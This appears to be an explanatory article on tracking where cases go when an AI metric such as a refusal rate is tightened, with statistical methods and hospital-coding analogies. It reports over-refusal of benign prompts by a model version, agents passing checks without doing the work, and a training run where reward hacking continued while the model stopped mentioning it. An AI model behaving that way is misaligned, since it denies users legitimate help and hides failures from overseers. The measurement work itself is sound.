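# Monitoring neighbouring and residual categories when an AI metric tightens

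## What an inflow is and why a tightened metric produces one

An AI metric is a number that summarises how a system behaves across a set of test cases, such as the share of questions a language model answers wrongly or the share of requests it declines. Developers use these metrics to compare versions of a model and decide whether one is fit for release. They can also include them in the reward used to train a model. Before anyone can compute a metric, a grader (a person, a program or another model) has to sort the outputs into categories.

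One of those categories, the target category, is usually the failure the developer wants to reduce. Tightening is any increase in pressure on the metric that counts this failure, whether through a new penalty in training, a maximum rate that a model must meet before release, a numerical goal for a team, or a stricter definition of the failure. When the target category shrinks after tightening, the cases that used to fall in it appear in other categories, some of which may contain the same failure in another form.

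A neighbouring category differs from the target category in one condition of its definition. If a refusal is defined as an output that declines the request and supplies nothing the user asked for, an output that declines but supplies a little of it falls in a neighbouring category. A residual category contains the outcomes that fit no other category, and it tends to have a name like "other", "unknown", "invalid" or "error". A category's inflow is the cases that enter it after the metric tightens. Its net inflow is the inflow minus the cases that left over the same period.

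### The arithmetic of shares

Guidance from the UN Statistics Division (2022) holds that the categories of a statistical classification must be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive. Every case has a category, in other words, and no case has two. For a scheme that meets both conditions, write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the shares of the n categories. Then

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 1

both before and after tightening, and the changes in the shares must add up to zero. If refusals lose eight percentage points, the other categories gain eight between them.

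Cases that leave one category must be counted in another, whatever the model does. A developer who fixed every refusal would also produce an inflow, into the category of full answers. An inflow alone therefore doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. That depends on which category grew and whether the cases that moved there still have the original failure.

The same arithmetic makes it easy to read too much into changes in two shares. Because all the shares are parts of one total, the share of partial answers tends to rise when the share of refusals falls, even if no refusal became a partial answer. The arithmetic also assumes that every case stays in the total, which may not be true.

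### A running example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer tests a model on 2,000 prompts about sensitive topics, such as how investigators detected a historical poisoning or what the symptoms of an overdose are. The prompts are all harmless, so refusing one is a failure. The developer then adds a penalty for refusals to the training reward and runs the same test again.

| Outcome | Before tightening | After tightening | Change in cases | Change in points |
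|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1,560 (78%) | 1,600 (80%) | +40 | +2 |
| Partial answer | 160 (8%) | 260 (13%) | +100 | +5 |
| Refusal | 240 (12%) | 80 (4%) | −160 | −8 |
| Other | 40 (2%) | 60 (3%) | +20 | +1 |

Refusals fell from 12% to 4%, a drop of two thirds, which is the figure a developer would probably report. But full answers rose by only 2 points. If everything short of a full answer counts as a failure, failures fell from 440 to 400, a drop of about 9%. Both calculations are correct, but which one better describes the change in the model depends largely on what the 100 additional partial answers contain, and the table doesn't show that.

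The totals also don't show which prompts moved. It may be that 160 prompts stopped drawing refusals, of which 40 now receive full answers, 100 receive partial answers and 20 land in "other", while every other prompt stayed where it was. But the totals would be the same if all 160 now received full answers and 120 prompts that used to receive full answers had dropped, 100 to partial answers and 20 to "other". The inflow into full answers would then be 160, and the net inflow would still be 40. The remedy would differ too, because in this second case the penalty would have fixed the refusals but made other responses worse. Distinguishing the two cases requires a transition table, which sets each prompt's old label against its new one.

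Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report a test similar to this example in *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones and sorted each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. They tested Meta's Llama 2 model with and without its original system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes each conversation). Meta had dropped that prompt after criticism of the model's needless refusals, some of it from an earlier version of the same paper. Without the prompt, full refusals fell from 38% to 14% and partial refusals from 21.6% to 15.6%, so full compliance rose from 40.4% to 70.4%. The improvement was real overall, and no net inflow into partial refusals offset it.

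In three of the ten prompt types, however, partial refusals rose as full refusals fell. Full compliance still rose by at least 20 percentage points in two of these types. In the third, questions that presuppose an absurd form of discrimination against a real group, it rose by just 4 points, while full refusals fell from 16% to 4% and partial refusals rose from 24% to 32%. Each type has only 25 prompts, so this last result amounts to three fewer full refusals, two more partial refusals and one more full answer, which are too few to support a conclusion. The breakdown by type does show how an overall total can hide an inflow in some parts of a test.

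### Three routes into another category

A penalty on refusals can produce partial answers without anyone intending it, because a reward that only subtracts a point for each refusal scores a thorough answer and a thin one the same. Training then reinforces whichever non-refusing outputs the model already tends to produce, and on a topic where it often refuses, many of those may be hedged or vague. Selection can have a similar effect without any training, since a team that picks the candidate model with the lowest refusal rate may unintentionally pick the one that hedges most.

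This is a change in the model's behaviour. The best sign of it is a shift in output on identical prompts with the grader held constant. *RefusalBench* (2026) ran three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 matched prompts about biological research, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were practically indistinguishable. Going by the majority of the five trials, version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had not, and no prompts moved the other way. The refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. The flow here was into refusals rather than out of them, but such a one-sided shift is hard to attribute to chance, and if the grader did not change, the shift must come from the model's behaviour.

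A model's behaviour can change without fixing the underlying failure. Suppose the model used to decline a question about overdose symptoms and now writes three sentences on the importance of taking medicines responsibly. The response may get a new label, but the user still hasn't been told the symptoms. An inflow in which the label changes but the underlying failure does not is relabelling. It can result from a superficial change in the output or from a change in the grading.

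In the purest case of relabelling, only the label on an output changes. Graders disagree about how to label a response that opens with a disclaimer and then supplies what the user wanted. The scheme in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) has four outcomes (complete refusal, partial refusal, no refusal and failure) and counts a response like "I do not endorse this, but you could" as a partial refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of how models refuse harmful requests in English and Somali, counts a disclaimer followed by substantive instructions as compliance. A developer who switched from the first rule to the second would see partial refusals fall and compliance rise without changing the model.

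Graders also misfile cases when the rule hasn't changed. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before they answer, used a language model to sort 4,065 refusals into safety refusals, refusals for lack of information, and "other". About 4% came back empty, and the analysis put those under "other" too. When the researchers read the responses in that category, most looked like ordinary safety refusals. This was a single round of grading with no tightening, but a metric that counted only the cases labelled as safety refusals would already have been too low, and it would have fallen further if the grader had chosen "other" more often.

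Finally, a case can drop out of the count. Many scoring scripts discard outputs that they cannot parse, which lowers the number of failures without producing an inflow in any category. In a variant of the running example, the penalised model gives no new answers of any kind, but returns a blank output for 160 prompts that it used to refuse. If the script discards the blanks, 1,840 outputs remain. Refusals are now 80 of 1,840, or 4.3%. Full answers rise from 78% to 84.8% (1,560 of 1,840), although the model has not fully answered any additional questions. The shares still sum to one because they are calculated from the smaller total.

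Keeping every case in the denominator removes the apparent progress in full answers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a similar rule for its compliance and refusal rates, counting ambiguous outputs in the denominator but never in the numerator. Applying the rule to the 160 blanks keeps full answers at their original 78%. The refusal rate still falls to 4%, however, and to account for that drop, the blanks need their own monitored category.

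The number of cases at stake depends on how the test's questions are framed. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measured the preferences of eight models with 11,528 calls, and it classified every response before scoring any because it treats a refusal as evidence about the measuring instrument rather than as missing data. When models were asked directly for an exchange rate between outcomes, 71.9% of responses were valid, compared with 92.3% for a more qualitative instrument. An analyst who kept only the valid responses would have discarded 28.1% of the data in the first case and 7.7% in the second, and then compared the remaining responses as though they were the same sort of sample.

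### Inflows that do no harm

A developer may want cases to move into a neighbouring category. Safe-completion training, for instance, rewards the most helpful answer that a safety policy allows, which for a risky request may well be a partial one. There is also some evidence that users would prefer partial answers to flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants rated 3,840 query-response pairs. Partial compliance, meaning general information without actionable detail or an explicit refusal, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

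That result should be applied with care to the 100 additional partial answers in the running example. Participants liked full compliance best, and the experiment's partial responses were deliberately vague so that they would appear cooperative while withholding specifics. A user may well find such a response less irritating than a refusal and still not get an answer. That could be the right outcome for a risky request, but a partial answer to a harmless prompt is at best a smaller failure than the refusal it replaced, and how much smaller depends on what the answer contains.

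### A case from the training of a large model

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by passing a check without doing the task properly. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training pressure had reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, hacking-related wording became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the fall. This comparison is not evidence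 about the cause of the 26% rise, which might have occurred anyway as the model learned which solutions would pass its checks. A count of hacking-related wording would have shown a large improvement in this run, and only a separate count taken from the solutions could show that the hacking had not declined.

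## Choosing the categories to watch and fixing their labels

Before tightening the metric, a developer needs to choose a second count, like the one Google took from its model's solutions. A developer that waits for the results can pick whichever count makes it look best.

### Negating the definition

The procedure starts from the definition of the target category, written as a list of conditions that must all hold. In the running example, the developer might count a case as a refusal when

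1. the prompt is harmless,
2. the test returns an output that the grader can read,
3. the output declines the request, and
4. the output supplies nothing that the user asked for.

A case stops counting as a refusal if any of the four conditions fails. The conditions can fail in 15 combinations (2⁴ − 1), but the four in which only one fails generally require the least change. These four are the neighbouring categories, and the developer finds them by negating one condition at a time.

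If the fourth condition fails, the output is a partial answer. If the third fails, the output doesn't decline but still gives none of the requested information, like the advice on taking medicines responsibly in place of overdose symptoms. The running example has no row for this kind of reply, so a grader would have to file it under "partial answer" or "other", and the developer should add a row before the first test. If the second fails, the output is blank or garbled. If the first fails, the prompt is removed from the test. For example, if someone decides that the question about a historical poisoning is too risky to call harmless, a refusal of it no longer counts in the numerator or the denominator.

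Developers often put conditions like the first two in code but leave them out of the written definition, so they are easy to overlook. A reviewer can find them by listing every rule that removes a case from the denominator, then following one prompt through the test and noting each point where it could end without a label. The model may return nothing or hit its length limit. A safety filter may block the output, the grader may decline to grade it, or the script may fail to parse the grader's reply.

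Such losses can fall very unevenly across models. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) studied how twelve language models fail at maths problems and lost 60 of 2,376 records (2.5%) in the pipeline. The grading model had returned an empty form for 43 of them, and the other 17 carried an error marker. One model lost 28 of its 198 records (14%), while five models lost none. An analyst who knows how many records are missing can bound the effect by counting them first as successes and then as failures.

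The resulting list may be too long to watch closely, so the developer should rank the categories by how little has to change for a failure to move into each one. A decision about the test set or the grading can move some failures without any change in the output. Other moves need only one stock output that works for every prompt, like "I don't know". A partial answer requires more change because the model has to fit it to the prompt.

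| Metric | Category to watch | Condition that fails | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Prompt dropped as harmful | The prompt is harmless | A decision about the test set |
| | Blank or unreadable output | The grader can read the output | One stock output |
| | Evasive reply | The output declines | A few general sentences on the topic |
| | Partial answer | The output supplies nothing | Some of the requested content |
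| Wrong answers | Question dropped as unanswerable | The question has a reference answer | A decision about the test set |
| | Abstention | The model commits to an answer | One stock output |
| | Unparsed answer | The grader can read the answer | A change of format |
| | Wrong answer marked correct | The grader finds a mismatch with the reference | A hedge that a lenient grader accepts |
| Agent task failures | Task dropped as infeasible | The task is feasible | A decision about the test set |
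| | Task handed back to the user | The agent submits finished work | One stock question |
| | Timeout or error | The run finishes normally | A stalled or crashed run |
| | Check passed without the work | The final state fails the check | A change to whatever the check inspects |

The order of the categories depends on whether the pressure is on the model or the team. A penalty in training acts on the model, which cannot edit the test set, so stock outputs belong at the top. If a team has a numerical goal to meet, exclusions move up, because the team can edit the test set and may have sincere reasons for doing so. Some agents can declare a task infeasible themselves, which makes that category as easy for the model to use as it is for the team.

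In the wrong-answer and agent metrics, a case that meets every condition except the last falls into the success category. Most cases that move there will probably be real improvements, but the category still needs watching because it also includes failures that the grader wrongly passes.

### Why exclusions belong on the list

Official hospital statistics show how to document exclusions well. HSCIC's *Indicator Specification* (2015), from the body that then ran England's health statistics, defines which deaths count towards a hospital mortality indicator. A death must fall between admission and 30 days after discharge. Each exclusion, such as stillbirths, day cases or patients who attend regularly by day or night, has its own entry with a field, a condition and usually a reason. The document also dates its changes, with 20 versions in just under four years. An analyst who sees deaths fall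 in early 2012 can check the history and find that the January 2012 version removed regular night attenders.

Canada's hospital standardised mortality ratio is the number of deaths in a hospital divided by the number expected for patients like its own, times 100. The Canadian Institute for Health Information, which calculates the ratio, left out patients whose main diagnosis was palliative care, so a hospital could improve its ratio by coding more of its dying patients as palliative. In 2007 the institute announced that it would publish the ratios of large hospitals, and it did so that November.

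In *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010* (2012), Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox analysed 12.6 million discharges from 606 hospitals outside Quebec. They recalculated the mortality ratio for each month and built a matching palliative ratio, which divides the number of patients with palliative care as their main diagnosis by the number expected from the 2004–2005 data. They adjusted the expected number for age, length of stay, metastatic cancer, the number of interventions and whether the case was medical or surgical.

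| | April 2004 – March 2006 | April 2006 – March 2008 | April 2008 – March 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality ratio | 99.60 | 97.96 | 91.06 |
| Palliative ratio | 100.72 | 121.74 | 149.56 |
| Palliative care as main diagnosis | 0.79% | 0.97% | 1.21% |
| Deaths, as a share of all discharges | 3.75% | 4.00% | 4.05% |

The mortality ratio fell by 8.55 points while the palliative ratio rose by 48.83. To estimate how much of the fall came from coding, the researchers put the palliative cases back into the mortality ratio. The data didn't show what main diagnosis those patients would otherwise have had, so they tried six versions of the calculation. The ratio fell in four of them, by at most 6.35 points, and rose in the other two, by up to 2.30. From the largest fall, they estimated that coding accounted for at least a quarter of the published improvement. They add that the recalculated ratios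 are not strictly comparable with the original, so this estimate is rough.

It is harder to tell whether publication caused the extra coding. Canadian hospitals had no formal standard for coding palliative care until the institute issued guidelines in 2006, shortly before it announced its plans to publish, and better recording would have raised the numbers anyway. Hospitals without published ratios provide a partial control. Their share of patients with any palliative code rose from 1.78% to 3.18%, compared with a rise from 1.67% to 3.40% in hospitals with published ratios. The increase was therefore about four-fifths as large in the hospitals without published ratios (1.40 points against 1.73). Those hospitals are smaller, and the researchers had to infer from case numbers which hospitals belonged to which group. Even so, the comparison suggests that the guidelines or a general trend caused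 most of the increase and that publication added to it.

The effect was also concentrated in a few hospitals, so they could not have been identified from a national total. In the last year of the study, 6 of the 84 hospitals with published ratios looked at least ten points worse when the palliative cases were added back. Those six had an average palliative ratio of 347.4, compared with 140.1 for the rest.

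Downar, Sibbald and Lazar say the mortality ratio is hard to interpret partly because the term "palliative" is hard to define and apply. *Do hospital standardized mortality ratios measure patient safety?* (2008), a study of hospitals in Winnipeg, concluded that differences in palliative coding and place of death made comparisons between facilities invalid.

England's National Health Service (NHS) took a different approach, which a developer could copy. Its mortality indicator does not adjust for palliative care, because hospital trusts record it too inconsistently. Instead, the NHS publishes the shares of hospital stays and deaths with a palliative code next to the indicator, and still does so in *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026). For 2014, HSCIC's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2015) put the share of deaths at 25.7%, up from 22.0% a year earlier,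 while the share of stays rose only from 1.2% to 1.3%. Among individual trusts, the share of deaths ranged from 0.0% to 48.3%. With that much variation, any adjustment for palliative care would have rewarded some trusts for their coding habits.

In the 2014 figures, trusts with unusually low mortality two years running had a palliative code on 28.5% of deaths, against 22.8% for trusts with unusually high mortality. The code cannot have directly caused the difference in mortality scores, since the indicator does not use it. But trusts that record palliative care thoroughly may also record patients' other illnesses thoroughly, which would raise their expected deaths and lower their score. A watched category can therefore point to a coding effect elsewhere in the data.

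The NHS now publishes eight sets of contextual figures with the indicator, including figures on deprivation, the coding of the main diagnosis and deaths outside hospital. *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) also lists nine trusts with a high percentage of invalid diagnosis codes and one with missing records. It describes a high score as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, and warns that some trusts have begun to record same-day emergency care in a different dataset, which may raise their score. Exclusions can make a metric look worse as well as better, and they need to be counted in both cases.

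For the refusal test, the equivalent would be to keep blanks and disputed prompts in the denominator where possible, and to publish the number of removed prompts next to the refusal rate.

### Holding the labels still

A count of a watched category is only useful if the category's label keeps its meaning. Chong and colleagues note that UK officials broadened the definition of palliative care in 2007 and narrowed it again in 2010, and the share of deaths coded as palliative rose and fell accordingly. To avoid this, a developer should keep the grading fixed throughout the comparison, including the rubric and its examples, the exact version of the grading model, its prompt, the rules for parsing its replies, and the order in which it tests the categories.

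That last item decided the main result in Beesetty's study, published in November 2026. The grading model checked for evidence of each type of failure separately. A script then gave each failure a single label by testing the types in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Of 1,546 failures, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one type. Nearly all of these combined "collapse" with "drift". In collapse, the model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it. In drift, an error in a later step spreads through the rest of the solution.

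Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when it was tested first, but drift was the most common in eleven of them when drift was tested first. Across the six testing orders that could make a difference, collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Only the residual category's share stayed the same, at 8.5%, because that category contained the failures with no evidence for any named type.

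Freezing the order prevents this kind of jump between two tests, but it doesn't remove the problem. The overlap ranged from 10.9% of failures in one model to 72.3% in another and tended to be higher in less accurate models. If a new model version produces fewer ambiguous failures, the type that the script tests first can lose share for that reason alone. Beesetty recommends reporting the overlap and, where the order changes which category is most common, also reporting the share of failures with any evidence for a category, which doesn't depend on the order. In the running example, the developer could record separately whether each output declines, whether it supplies any requested content and whether it is readable, then derive the labels.

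The grader's prompt deserves the same care, because for monitoring purposes changing a grading model's prompt amounts to changing the grader. Beesetty compared the grading model, Claude Sonnet 5, with native speakers of the eleven languages in the test. The model and the speakers agreed on whether the answer was correct in 97.8% of 178 transcripts, but they agreed on whether a wrong answer was a case of collapse in only 50.7% of 142, which is close to chance. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first in 83.5% of the cases to which both gave a definite label, which suggests that the category itself was not the problem. Beesetty then gave the same model the instructions that the people had received. Its agreement with the second group rose from about half to 82.1%, and its new labels matched its earlier ones in 58.5% of cases.

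Disagreement between people and the grader can also come from a faulty test, so the disputed items are worth reading before changing the grader. Much of the excess in the model's collapse labels came from two problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations were missing a clause, so the questions no longer matched their reference answers.

Once the grading is frozen, the developer needs to establish a baseline by running the same test several times before the tightening and recording the share of every category on the list. A single measurement isn't enough if a category's share is already changing. For example, the NHS's palliative share of deaths rose across five successive publications, each covering twelve months, from 22.0% to 23.6%, 24.6%, 25.3% and 25.7%. Anyone who had introduced a target midway and compared one figure from before it with one from after would have credited the target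 with a rise that had already begun. The spread of the baseline figures also gives the noise limit needed for calibrated alerts.

The baseline should end before anyone can react to the new pressure. Chong and colleagues excluded the two years in which the coding guidelines and the published ratios appeared, and compared the two years before with the two years after. A development team may start adjusting prompts as soon as it hears of a target, so the announcement date matters as much as the date the target takes effect.

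### Bridging a change of definition

Sometimes the definition has to change. The old rubric may turn out to be faulty, or a stricter definition may itself be the tightening. Statistical offices meet this problem whenever a new edition of the international classification of causes of death comes into use. Their solution is bridge coding: they code one set of death certificates under both editions. The comparability ratio for a category is then

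comparability ratio = cases under the new definition ÷ cases under the old definition

with both counts taken from the same certificates. A ratio of 1 means that the change made no net difference to the category's size.

Suppose the developer in the running example also revised the rubric for partial answers between the two tests. To measure the effect of the revision, graders label 400 of the outputs from before the tightening under both rubrics. They find 32 partial answers under the old rubric and 40 under the new one, a ratio of 1.25. Multiplying the 160 partial answers in the first test by this ratio gives an expected 200 under the new rubric. The count after tightening was 260, so about 40 of the 100 additional partial answers come from the rubric change and 60 from the model.

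These figures have a wide margin of error. If 30 outputs are partial answers under both rubrics, 2 under the old one only and 10 under the new one only, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.03 to 1.51. The rubric could account for as few as 5 or as many as 82 of the additional cases. National statistics offices can use very large numbers of certificates. A developer with an automated grader can usually relabel all 2,000 outputs cheaply if they were stored, which removes the sampling error.

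The ratio also describes only the old outputs. If the new rubric differs mainly in how it treats disclaimers, and the tightened model writes many more of them, a ratio from before the tightening will understate the effect of the rubric change. It is safer to label samples from before and after the tightening under both rubrics.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

A frozen grader still makes mistakes, and they bias the shares that it reports. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it applies a label to an output that deserves it. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it withholds the label from an output that doesn't. If θ is the true share of a category, the grader will on average report a share of

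p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

where the first term is the cases it labels rightly and the second is the false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as graders, with q₁ and q₀ estimated from a calibration set of outputs that people have also labelled.

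Suppose the grader in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 for partial answers. Real graders can come close to these rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model that judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (0.968).

Before tightening, the grader labels 160 outputs, or 8%, as partial answers. The correction gives (0.08 − 0.03) ÷ 0.82 = 6.1%, or about 122 outputs. The grader found about 104 of those and mislabelled another 56 outputs as partial answers, so over a third of the outputs with that label are wrong. After tightening, the reported 13% corrects to 12.2%, or about 244 outputs. The corrected rise is therefore 122 outputs, compared with 100 in the table.

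Subtracting the equation for the first test from the equation for the second shows why the table's figure was too small:

change in p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × change in θ

The false alarms largely cancel, and the reported change is the true change multiplied by 0.82. An imperfect grader will on average shrink a change but can't create or reverse one, as long as its error rates stay constant and it does better than chance. This helps with monitoring, which is mostly concerned with changes.

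*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small. With a divisor of 0.82, an error of one percentage point in the estimated specificity moves the corrected share by roughly one point. With a weak grader and a divisor of 0.2, the same error moves it by nearly five points. The final interval should therefore include the uncertainty from the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this by resampling the calibration results along with the data 10,000 times.

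The correction also cannot help when a grader reports no cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the automated check found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. When p is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the sensitivity. Only people reading outputs that the grader had passed could have found those defects.

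### When the errors change with the model

The correction depends on q₁ and q₀ staying the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one calibration can serve several models only if the grader errs at the same rates on all of them. For this purpose, the versions of a model before and after tightening count as separate models.

An experiment from October 2026 shows how the assumption can fail with a grader that never changes. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray, while a vision-language model judged from a camera image whether each attempt succeeded. The judge did not influence the training, which used only successes that the simulator had confirmed. Across 20 repetitions, the success rate averaged 97.0% with this training and 66.8% without it.

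The failure of interest was the hover, where the arm still holds the cube above the tray floor. With training, hovers fell from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%, and hovers that the judge passed as successes fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. But the judge passed 50.0% of the remaining hovers, compared with 31.1% without training, a difference of 18.9 points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1).

The mix of failures explains this. When the cube hovers below the rim of the tray, the rim can hide the gap under the cube from the camera. Without training, the judge passed 431 of 499 hovers below the rim (86%) and 66 of 1,093 at or above it (6%). With training, it passed 82 of 91 below the rim (90%) and 4 of 84 at or above it (5%). Its error rate at each height barely changed, but training removed most of the high, obvious hovers and left a larger proportion of the low ones.

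The main result comes from one judge, one task and one camera position in a simulation, and the arm's controller design may have contributed to it. Refitting the controller to all attempts, good and bad, raised the judge's miss rate by 10.3 points on its own. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with language models. It does show that a fixed grader's error rates can change, and the mechanism requires only that training remove easily recognised failures faster than subtle ones.

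If sensitivity fell by the same amount in the running example, from 0.85 to 0.66, the reported 13% would correspond to a true share of 15.9%, or 317 partial answers instead of the 244 calculated earlier. The rise since the first test would then be 195 cases, nearly twice the 100 in the table.

The developer can check for this by having people read a sample of the 1,740 outputs that the grader did not label as partial answers after tightening. If sensitivity is still 0.85, the grader missed about 37 partial answers, and a random sample of 200 should contain about 4 of them. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.66, it missed about 108, and the sample should contain about 12. Reading more of the outputs near the boundary of the definition, such as short answers and answers with long disclaimers, would probably find missed cases faster, but the developer would then have to weight the results to correct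 for the uneven sampling.

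## Measuring how much moved and where it went

The simplest measure of an inflow is the net change in a category's share, but it doesn't show how many cases moved or where they came from. In the running example, there were 240 refusals before tightening and 260 partial answers after it, so anywhere from 0 to 240 prompts could have moved from refusal to partial answer.

### The transition table

On a fixed test set, a developer can determine how much moved and where it went by running the same prompts through the old and new models and pairing the two labels for each prompt. In the transition table for the running example, each row is a label before tightening and each column is a label after it.

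| Before ↓ / After → | Full | Partial | Refusal | Other | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,490 | 45 | 10 | 15 | 1,560 |
| Partial | 50 | 95 | 8 | 7 | 160 |
| Refusal | 50 | 115 | 60 | 15 | 240 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 2 | 23 | 40 |
| Total after | 1,600 | 260 | 80 | 60 | 2,000 |

The 1,668 prompts on the diagonal kept their label, and the other 332 (16.6%) changed label. The totals alone would have shown only that at least 160 did.

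The "partial" column gives the inflow to partial answers: 45 prompts from full answers, 115 from refusals and 5 from "other", or 165 in all. The "partial" row gives the outflow, which is 50 to full answers, 8 to refusals and 7 to "other", or 65 in all. The net inflow is 100, as before, and it came from refusals, which had a net loss of 107 prompts to partial answers. Full answers and "other" had net gains of 5 and 2 from partial answers.

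The "refusal" row shows what happened to the 180 prompts that the model stopped refusing. Of these, 50 (28%) now get a full answer, 115 (64%) get a partial one and 15 (8%) fall in "other". The new model also refuses 20 prompts that the old one didn't.

### Testing whether a flow is one-sided

Some of these moves would happen by chance, so the developer needs to know which flows are too lopsided for chance to explain. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no results that uses only the pairs that disagree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems and two methods. Both methods succeed on 7 problems and both fail on 4, so the test ignores those 11. The new method fixes 8 problems that the old one got wrong and breaks 1 that the old one got right. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, these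 nine disagreements would behave like nine coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would have a 3.9% chance of occurring (20 of 512 possible outcomes).

For larger counts there is a convenient approximation. If b prompts moved one way and c moved back, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when both directions are equally likely. For moves between refusal and partial answer, it is (115 − 8)² ÷ 123 = 93.1, which rules out chance for any practical purpose. For moves between full and partial answer, it is (45 − 50)² ÷ 95 = 0.26, an entirely ordinary result. The growth in partial answers therefore came from refusals.

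The test shows only that about as many prompts gained a full answer as lost one. The 45 losses may still be real effects of the penalty. A penalty that improved the model's answers about medicine but made its answers about history less complete could produce the same balance, so the comparison is worth repeating by topic.

The same method works for any pair of conditions run on the same items. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests what models do when a supplied text conflicts with what they know, compared several prompt formats on 902 items. When one format replaced the baseline, DeepSeek-V3 started adopting the false answer on 22 items and stopped on 5. The net change was only 1.9 percentage points, but the exact test gives p = 0.002.

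A table with four categories contains six pairs, and testing each pair separately at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm up to about a quarter of the time. Bowker's test, from 1948, avoids this by testing the whole table at once. It adds up McNemar's statistic over every pair of categories:

T = Σ (nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ)² ÷ (nᵢⱼ + nⱼᵢ), summed over all pairs i < j

where nᵢⱼ is the number of prompts that moved from category i to category j. The contributions in the running example are as follows.

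| Move | Prompts | Reverse move | Contribution to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to partial | 115 | 8 | 93.1 |
| Refusal to full | 50 | 10 | 26.7 |
| Refusal to other | 15 | 2 | 9.9 |
| Full to other | 15 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Partial to other | 7 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Full to partial | 45 | 50 | 0.3 |

The terms for the six pairs sum to T = 131.3. With six pairs, T would exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time if every flow were balanced. Almost all of the total comes from the three pairs that involve refusals, as expected if the penalty on refusals caused the change.

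The manual entry for *symmetry*, a command in the statistics package Stata, applies the test to a survey of 344 people who were asked whether they agreed with President Reagan's handling of foreign affairs, once before the Iran–Contra affair became public and once after. T is 14.9 across three pairs of answers, and 9.3 of that comes from the pair in which 56 people went from agreeing to disagreeing and 28 went the other way. The command also offers an exact version of the test, which is better when many cells are nearly empty.

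Stata reports the Stuart–Maxwell test next to Bowker's. It tests whether the category totals changed, and the two tests can give different results. Suppose 40 prompts went from full to partial, 40 from partial to refusal and 40 from refusal to full, with no moves back. Every total, and every share on a dashboard, would stay the same. The Stuart–Maxwell statistic would be zero, while Bowker's would be 120. A developer who wants to know about relabelling needs Bowker's test, because it compares the number of moves in each direction between each pair of categories.

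T grows with the size of the test set, so it can't show which of two tests of different sizes had more lopsided flows. *Visualization for Departures from Symmetry with the Power-Divergence-Type Measure in Square Contingency* (Urasaki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that runs from 0, when every flow is balanced, to 1, when every flow goes only one way. One version is T divided by the number of prompts that moved, which here gives 131.3 ÷ 332 = 0.40.

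### Churn

A language model normally chooses its words with some randomness, so it may answer a prompt fully in one run and partially in the next. Label changes that occur without any change to the model are called churn. Churn inflates the gross inflow into a category, so a developer who reported that "165 prompts became partial answers" would be including churn in the count.

On average, however, churn moves as many cases in one direction as in the other. Suppose a prompt draws a partial answer with probability u and a full answer otherwise. In two runs of the same model, the chance of going from full to partial is (1 − u)u, which equals the chance of going from partial to full, u(1 − u). McNemar's and Bowker's tests take this balance as their null hypothesis.

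The amount of churn depends on the model and its settings. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 test items with the identical command. The score flipped between right and wrong on 1.3% of items, while overall accuracy moved by 0.02 points. Small rounding errors can cause this even with deliberate randomness switched off. Changes to the hardware or serving software that should have made no difference flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of items.

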